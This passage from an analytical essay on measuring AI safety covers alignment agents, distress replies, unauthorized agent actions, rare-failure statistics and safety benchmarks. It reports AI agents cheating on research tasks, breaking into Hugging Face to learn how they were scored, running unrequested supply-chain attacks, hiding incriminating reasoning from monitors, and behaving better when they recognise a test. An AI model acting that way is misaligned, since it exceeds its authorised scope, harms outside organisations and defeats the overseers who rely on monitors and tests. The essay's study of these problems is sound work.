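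The same is true of a model much closer to a commercial product. Chen and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on a Petri test of all ten faults. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Getting so close with so little data is impressive, although Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this test. Even after full training, the released model was well short of a perfect score.

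Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the test. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and may have failed to recognize some tricks.

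*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on harder questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, so we can't assume their success would extend to faults that nobody knows how to measure.

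For faults that researchers can measure, cost may matter most. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the computers that train the model. A developer could afford to repeat that for every new model. The fault would still need managing, but the cost might be too small for anyone to mind.

### Replies to people in distress

People also talk to chatbots when they are suicidal or losing touch with reality. They usually aren't trying to get around a safeguard, so it might seem easier to make the replies safe and keep them safe.

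OpenAI published its first detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), after updating GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The table gives the main numbers.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
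| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies on an automated test of hard cases, before and after the update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

Many people are exposed even though the percentages of users are small. Among every 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

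The improvement seems clearly due to OpenAI training the model on what good replies look like. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. But in a test of short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it guarantees a low starting score, and almost any change to the model would probably have raised it. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. For real use, OpenAI reported the percentage drop in bad replies but not how common they had been, so outsiders can't work out how many remained.

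Later models didn't improve steadily. In November 2025 GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges. Early data from real use also hinted at a decline on emotional reliance, but not on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores on a self-harm test for four successive models:

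| Model | Acceptable replies on the self-harm test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% |

The last two scores don't differ significantly. By then OpenAI had also started testing with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, because some of the older tests were saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high to be distinguished. On the new tests, GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor.

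OpenAI has since reported that new safeguards improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In September 2026 it also reported large gains for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, on conversations where the danger becomes clear only from context. These results come from the company's own tests.

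The outside commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in that model's results on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. But he was reading OpenAI's numbers, so his assessment isn't an independent check. An outsider would need access to private conversations to check the rates in real use. Clinicians with no ties to OpenAI could more easily write their own test cases and compare successive models on them.

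For now this problem is only managed. GPT-5.1 Instant's scores dipped without any attack, because some of the earlier improvement didn't fully carry over when OpenAI replaced one model with another.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Unauthorized actions by AI agents became a much more visible problem in 2026. Earlier models weren't capable enough to do much damage this way, but agents that can complete longer tasks without help can also do more that nobody asked for. In late 2023, the best models tested by the UK institute completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%.

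In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that it had discovered, during one of its own cyber evaluations, that its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches victims by tampering with software or services they rely on.

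In a larger incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation scored them.

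We can't infer from these incidents how often an agent misbehaves when booking flights, because they happened in tests of hacking ability, where the agents already had the skills and an incentive to use them. Some of the apparent growth may also come from people looking harder. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, which it could only find by checking.

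Giving successive models the same test shows a trend better. The institute did this in simulations that put no real target at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were switched off for Astra's test.

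OpenAI's own measurements, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), went in the opposite direction. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Both results could be right, because Astra might be better behaved in ordinary programming and worse in a hacking exercise. The institute's figure also counts completed attacks, so it could rise because Astra is better at finishing attacks, even if it is no more inclined to start them.

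Some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehavior that the monitors missed. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Even if the rate of misbehavior per task halved, the number of incidents could still rise if AI systems were given more tasks. With three times as many tasks, there would be 50% more incidents.

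Developers are managing this problem with isolation, monitoring and people who can stop an agent. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent completely cut off from outside networks couldn't attack outsiders while the separation held. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be contained, and many useful agents need network access.

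### Why some categories improved more than others

The categories differ in four ways that seem to matter: whether an opponent adapts, how clearly people can define a failure, how much developers have spent on addressing it, and how greater capability affects it.

| Category | Does an opponent adapt? | Is failure clearly defined? | Effect of greater capability | Closest end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
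| Jailbreaks | Yes | Fairly clearly, for narrow categories such as biological misuse | Little by itself | Managed |
| Trained-in faults | Only for some | Yes, where good benchmarks exist | Helps, because AI agents can do the repairs | Reduced, but without an agreed threshold |
| Replies to people in distress | Rarely | Clinicians often disagree | Unclear | Managed |
| Unauthorized actions by agents | No outside opponent, but agents may evade monitors | Yes, when the limits are explicit | Hurts, unless control improves too | Managed |

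The evidence that spending on protection works is strongest for jailbreaks. Davies's team found that protection varied widely within a single model, and FAR.AI found that it varied widely between models facing the same attacks. Adaptive attackers didn't prevent progress in either case, but they are a good reason to expect the work to continue.

A safety problem can remain unsolved even without an adversary. OpenAI had clinical help and few users who were trying to provoke a bad reply, but its scores still went up and down. The lack of a clear definition probably contributed. An automated researcher can test 150 methods against a benchmark, but it can't do much when clinicians disagree about the standard.

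Growing model capability makes future rates of these harms hard to predict from past ones. The skills that let Claude Opus 4.8 repair a smaller model are close to those an agent needs to break into a company. Where greater capability makes a harm worse, developers have to improve their defenses just to keep the harm from increasing. If a monitor had stopped three quarters of Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, the rate would have fallen from 29.2% to 7.3%, which is still higher than Sol's rate of 6.3% without the monitor.

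## How much testing would show that a harm has been eliminated?

Testers can compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because both models failed often enough for testers to count the failures. A better system might pass every test. That would show that its failures are rarer than some level, which we can calculate, but no number of passed tests can prove that the problem is gone.

### What a clean record rules out

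Suppose the online shop sends its assistant $n$ test messages. Each has the same chance $p$ of causing a leak, and the trials are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the chances for the others. The chance of seeing no leaks at all is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, so the highest leak rate that still fits a clean record is the solution of

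$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ clean tests, the shop can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below $3/n$, a bound known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$.

A thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If the risky situation arises a million times a day, that rate means up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure, and even at that rate there could be one failure a day.

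The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

The bound never reaches zero, however many tests the shop runs. Suppose one assistant has no access to the address database, while another leaks an address once in ten million conversations. Both will almost certainly get through 100,000 tests without a leak, so those results can't show that the leak has been eliminated only in the first.

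Tests are much more useful for showing that a harm is below a threshold. The shop tolerates one leak per 100,000 conversations, so 300,000 conversations without a leak would be enough to show that it meets that limit. It can run far fewer tests if it tests only attempts to extract an address. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such an attempt, the filter can miss one attempt in 100 and still meet the limit, and 300 attempts without a leak are enough to show that it doesn't miss more. This works only if the shop has correctly measured how often attempts occur and its testers are as good at extracting addresses as real thieves.

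The shop also has to notice the leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about a claim that a drug caused no serious side effects: how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. If the shop's checking program catches only half of leaks, 1,000 clean tests give only as much evidence as 500 tests in which every leak would be caught, and the bound doubles to 0.6%.

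The rule also helps interpret published results. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%.

### Trying again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries has the same form as the chance of a catastrophe over many years:

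$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.001, a single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 10% in 100 tries, 63% in 1,000, and 95% in 3,000. A thief with a simple script can make 3,000 tries in an afternoon.

A weak system can pass testing by chance. By the same formula, a developer who runs 1,000 tests on this system has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The developer might then release it, and the first thief to make 1,000 tries would probably succeed.

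The shop can respond by limiting $k$. If it blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, the thief's chance per account falls to about 1%. He can open more accounts, but that takes time and makes him easier to notice.

### When trials are not independent

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, and AI tests often aren't. Suppose the shop's 1,000 test messages consist of ten tricks, each worded in 100 ways. If all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the shop has effectively run only ten tests. The rule of three is too rough for so few tests, but the exact equation gives a bound of 26% instead of 0.3%.

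Dependence also changes what an attacker can do. Here are two assistants that both leak in 0.1% of attempts on average:

- The first has a 0.1% chance of leaking in response to any message. A thief who sends one message 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an address.
- The second always leaks in response to one message in 1,000 and never in response to the rest. A thief who repeats a single message has only a 0.1% chance, however long he continues. But a thief who tries many different messages may find the one that works, and then it works every time, for him and for everyone he tells.

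A test that reports only the average can't distinguish these assistants, although the second is much worse once somebody publishes the message.

Independence matters for safeguards too. If the shop uses two filters that each miss one attack in 1,000, together they will miss one in a million only if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Two filters trained on similar examples probably miss some of the same attacks for the same reason.

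### A million years of flying

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. Some aircraft systems must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see such a system fail once. The wait is 1.1 million years with one copy running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

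Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after its programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are easy to find and get fixed early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures.

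Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what to expect from a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For someone with no other evidence, they put the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If the only evidence is 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. The chance reaches 99% only for the next ten hours or so. Most people have other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a feasible amount of testing adds little to it when the required reliability is extremely high. After testing a system for 1,000 hours, an observer can be confident that it will run for a million without failing only if they were almost that confident before the test.

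The best-known calculation of this kind is about self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as those drivers. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

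That assumes the cars kill no one. If they killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to test for those. The harms that matter most are usually the hardest to test for, because people have already made them rare.

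This does not imply a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers had wrongly said they proposed one. They noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. Similarly, running 3 million prompts through an AI system is far easier than flying for a million years, but someone still has to grade 3 million answers correctly and show that the prompts resemble real ones.

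### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. A model that had a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer and one that had almost no chance may both pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that a small test doesn't contain. Their method works like this:

1. Take a sample of messages, say 1,000, and measure each one's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model responds with the harmful behavior. Researchers can calculate the chance of a particular answer from the model's own word probabilities, or they can send the same message many times and count.
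2. Keep the ten messages with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores will lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of messages expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

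In an invented sample of 1,000 messages, the most dangerous message in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of working, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance.

| How rare the message is | Chance that it works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-8}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-2}$ | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10^{-1}$ | Forecast |

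Each tenfold increase in the number of messages halves the exponent. The developer might see no harmful answers in the sample, but the worst of 100,000 messages is forecast to get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 messages, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 messages to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the messages. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

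These forecasts are impressive for such small samples, but some were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If nearly three quarters were within a factor of ten, many of the others must have missed by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, for example to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

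The longest forecast covered 1,000 times as many messages as the sample, but a popular product may receive billions. Jones and colleagues also drew the sample and the later messages from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. A developer can use the method to predict that a model with no recorded failures will soon have one, but not to show that a harm has been eliminated, because the fitted line always gives a probability above zero.

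### Why the formula is too generous to AI systems

The rule of three requires test messages that are a fair sample of those the system will receive, which safety benchmarks rarely provide. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Most reported a simple pass rate, typically with no margin of error.

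Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the failure rate was 2.2% for self-harm and 4.9% for hateful content. Requests for hateful content were also nearly three times as common, so in real use the model probably went along with them six or seven times as often as with self-harm requests. This correction only covers ordinary users, because attackers deliberately look for the cases that the testers missed.

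Results from one setting may not apply in another. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in a coding test, but at least one succeeded in a test where it operated a computer through its screen.

Developers also keep changing the system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. Taken strictly, this means the count of clean tests restarts at zero with every update. A developer who wants a bound of one in a million for a model that changes monthly would need to run about 100,000 tests a day. Some of the old evidence surely carries over to a slightly modified model, but nobody knows how much. OpenAI's scores on replies to people in distress fell between one version of ChatGPT and the next, even though the company was trying to improve them.

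A system can change even when its developer doesn't modify it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that an agent with a memory may store something misleading in one conversation and rely on it in a later one. If the shop's testers always start with an empty memory, they will never see this failure.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a factory part, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because tests often contain clues that give them away, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

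Developers now report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, used a method that examines the model's internal activity as well as its words. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. The notes also break the results down by turn, meaning a single contribution to a conversation:

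| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Words only | 0.8% |
| Both internal signs and words | 0.3% |

A tester who read only the model's words would have found suspicion in 1.1% of turns, while the internal method found clear signs of it in 6.8%. Anthropic considered the overall rate low. Based on this and other evidence, it believed it understood the model's unusual behavior reasonably well.

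Later cards suggest that the problem persists. Anthropic called the rates for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

If a model recognized a random 29% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, a thousand clean tests would provide as much evidence as 710, and the bound would rise only from 0.3% to 0.42%. The danger is that recognition isn't random. The scenarios most likely to provoke serious misbehavior tend to be dramatic and unlike ordinary work, so they may also be the easiest to recognize. A developer could then get almost no valid results from the tests that mattered, and would be left with the ones the model would have passed anyway.

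A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. To see whether suspicion affected Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests. According to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while most other results barely changed. So the tests may have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic offered another explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thought this should be fairly easy to check.

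### Evidence from outside the test

Only an argument about how the system works, such as a design review or a formal proof, can support a claim that a harm has been eliminated, because testing can only put an upper limit on how often a fault causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence about how the system works as supporting a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no fault of the relevant kind.

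The two kinds of evidence can work together. Suppose the shop's security engineer is 90% confident, after a review of the design, that no route for a leak exists. She then runs 1,000 tests and sees no leaks. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how often a leak would occur if the review had missed a route.

| Leak rate if the review missed a route | Chance of 1,000 clean tests anyway | Her confidence that no route exists |
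|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 96% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90.1% |

The tests almost rule out a large hole but give her very little evidence about a tiny one. For the tiny hole, she would do better to have a second person review the design.

A good track record provides less assurance than one might expect. If a developer's method has worked on all ten systems so far and we know nothing else about it, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that it will work on the next one. The formula assumes that the next system is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each new AI model is more capable than the last.

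The best additional evidence that a system's failure rate is below a threshold usually comes from real use. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, lists simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies among the car industry's alternatives to driving hundreds of millions of miles before release. An AI developer can likewise release a system to a few customers, check a random sample of conversations, and expand only while the failure rate stays low. Real users send the realistic messages that a benchmark lacks, and there is no test for the system to recognize.

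This works for failures that a company can detect and people can recover from, such as a wrong answer about a parcel. It is a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill thousands of people, because the first evidence would be the disaster itself. If a developer can't argue convincingly from the design that such a harm has been eliminated, a pilot study with no failures can't substitute for that argument.

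## What should be measured when a problem has no end point?

People who manage a problem can never declare it over, so they need other ways to tell whether they are doing well. Suppose the online shop's staff block a dozen new tricks this month, twice as many as last month. The staff may have become better at finding tricks, or thieves may have become better at inventing them, and the count doesn't show which. Few safety benchmarks were built to measure how well a problem is being managed, though they are an obvious place to look for a better number.

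### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most test only risks defined in advance. They searched preprints and the leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers that mentioned a benchmark together with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". After discarding irrelevant papers, they worked in batches, recording the same features of each benchmark. New batches stopped revealing new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each entry.

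They sorted the benchmarks by two questions: whether people are watching for the risk, and whether they understand it.

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A fixed list of published jailbreaks | 170 |
| Anticipated, but not yet understood | New jailbreaks that an automated search discovers | 33 |
| Understood in other research, but neglected in safety tests | A model failing on data unlike its training data | 5 |
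| Unforeseen | Herd behavior that emerges when several AI agents interact | 2 |

The last number is less alarming than it looks, because nobody can write test items for a risk nobody has thought of. At best, researchers can let systems run and watch for surprises. The third number is harder to excuse, since researchers already understand these failures and could test for them now. For a managed problem, the second row matters most. The shop's next leak will probably come from a new version of an old trick, and a fixed list contains only the old version. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks used fixed data.

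Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks reported a pass or fail rate as their main or only result. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction, such as an industry standard. On a pass or fail test, an assistant that reveals one address gets the same score as one that publishes the whole customer database. They warn that their exact counts depend on judgment and are better read as trends, but small errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

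### From refusals to exposure

A typical safety benchmark counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 such requests in 314 categories taken from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. A second AI model scores each reply 1 if it refuses, 0 if it helps with the request, and 0.5 if it is unclear. The refusal rate is the share of replies that score 1.

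This rate doesn't reflect exposure, because the benchmark's authors wrote a similar number of requests for each category, whether real users ask about it daily or almost never. The correction that Yu and colleagues used to compare self-harm with hateful content adjusts for this:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{exposure}$$

Their results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, also cover violence and sexual content. The exposure figures are the share of messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

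| Category | Refusal rate | Exposure | Estimated failures per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model failed to refuse sexual content about nine times as often as self-harm content. When exposure is included, the two differ by a factor of about a thousand.

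The figures above come from the paper's appendix, where the multiplication works and sexual content is by far the more common failure. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and final results for violence and sexual content but not their exposures, so violence appears to be nearly ten times as common a failure as sexual content.

The estimates depend heavily on which conversations are used to measure exposure. *WildChat* also reports figures for ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations, in which the same software flagged only 0.08% of messages as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those exposures, Haiku's estimated failures drop to about 155 per million for sexual content and 91 for violence. Sexual content still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from nearly tenfold to less than twofold. A developer therefore needs to measure exposure in its own product to get a usable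 estimate.

The two numbers being multiplied also describe different kinds of requests. Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs to be clearly risky, while moderation software may flag a battle scene in a novel. Yu and colleagues, who don't claim precision, argue that even a rough measure of exposure can change which failure looks most urgent, and the example shows this.

### What a refusal leaves out

Counting refusals, even perfectly, doesn't measure harm. A model that refuses every request gets full marks on AIR-Bench but is useless. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, and other researchers have built tests to catch it. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page in a Stanford laboratory's benchmark catalog, describes one such test, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. For example, a model should answer a programmer who asks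 how to kill a process on a computer.

Some requests are harmful only in certain settings. In one example, Zeng and colleagues tell the model that it works at a bank and ask it to decide whether a customer with a credit score of 720 should get a $50,000 loan. They include such requests because regulators in several countries worry about automated decisions. But a bank might reasonably want the model to answer if an employee reviews every decision.

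A refusal may also fail to prevent anything. The person can ask a different model, or divide the request into innocent-looking pieces, which a test with one question and one answer will miss. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks were tests of this kind. And when a model helps, nobody is hurt unless the person has the means and the intention to act on the answer. Halving the number of harmful answers might therefore halve the damage, or hardly reduce it if the same few determined people still get what they need.

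A developer should look at a model's worst categories as well as its average, because an attacker needs only one weak spot and an average can hide it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, models were good at refusing hate speech overall, but many of them often wrote it when it targeted people for their occupation or genetic makeup.

### Safer, or only more capable?

Suppose the shop switches to a newer model and the safety score rises from 70 to 80. The supplier may have improved the safeguards, or the new model may be better at understanding questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often benchmarks fail to separate the two. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

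Their method had three steps:

1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model. The weights came from principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. That single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.
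3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. They treat anything under 40% as low.

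| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
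| WMDP (three parts) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons or attack computers | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. On MT-Bench, which developers used to measure alignment, a company could have raised its score just by training a larger model. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, the more capable models of the time scored worse. They were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

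The WMDP result is true almost by definition, because knowing more about biology includes knowing more about dangerous biology. It doesn't show whether a model's safeguards stop it from sharing what it knows. The sycophancy result is more informative, but it reflects how developers trained models in 2024 and earlier and need not hold for later ones. Chen and colleagues' AI agents have since trained much of the sycophancy out of small models without making them significantly less capable. The low correlations are also uncertain, because with only 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 40% before we can be fairly sure it isn't chance. Still, the weak result for jailbreaks is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's later finding that capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack.

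A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, whether or not safety work caused the improvement. The correlation matters for judging whether safety work deserves the credit or more funding. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models grow. That seems right for allocating research money, but a company that wants to know how much harm its product does should still measure how often it repeats misconceptions.

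To find out what a safeguard achieved, a developer can test the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers would follow a rule requiring this comparison, because developers have ignored similar rules. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes questions with clear answers only for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind still reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result, even though those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues prefer measures designed to exclude capability.

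Calibration shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. One says it is 90% sure every time and gets 90 right, while the other says it is 60% sure and gets 60 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

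$$0.9 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.09$$

$$0.6 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

The first model looks much better calibrated than the second on the Brier score, but the only difference is that it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure that compares only the stated confidence with the share of right answers gives both models a perfect score of zero. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

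### Measures for work that continues

None of these scores shows whether the shop's weekly patching is keeping up. Five other measures come closer, but each can improve without anyone becoming safer, either because someone manipulates it or because the people collecting it are careless.

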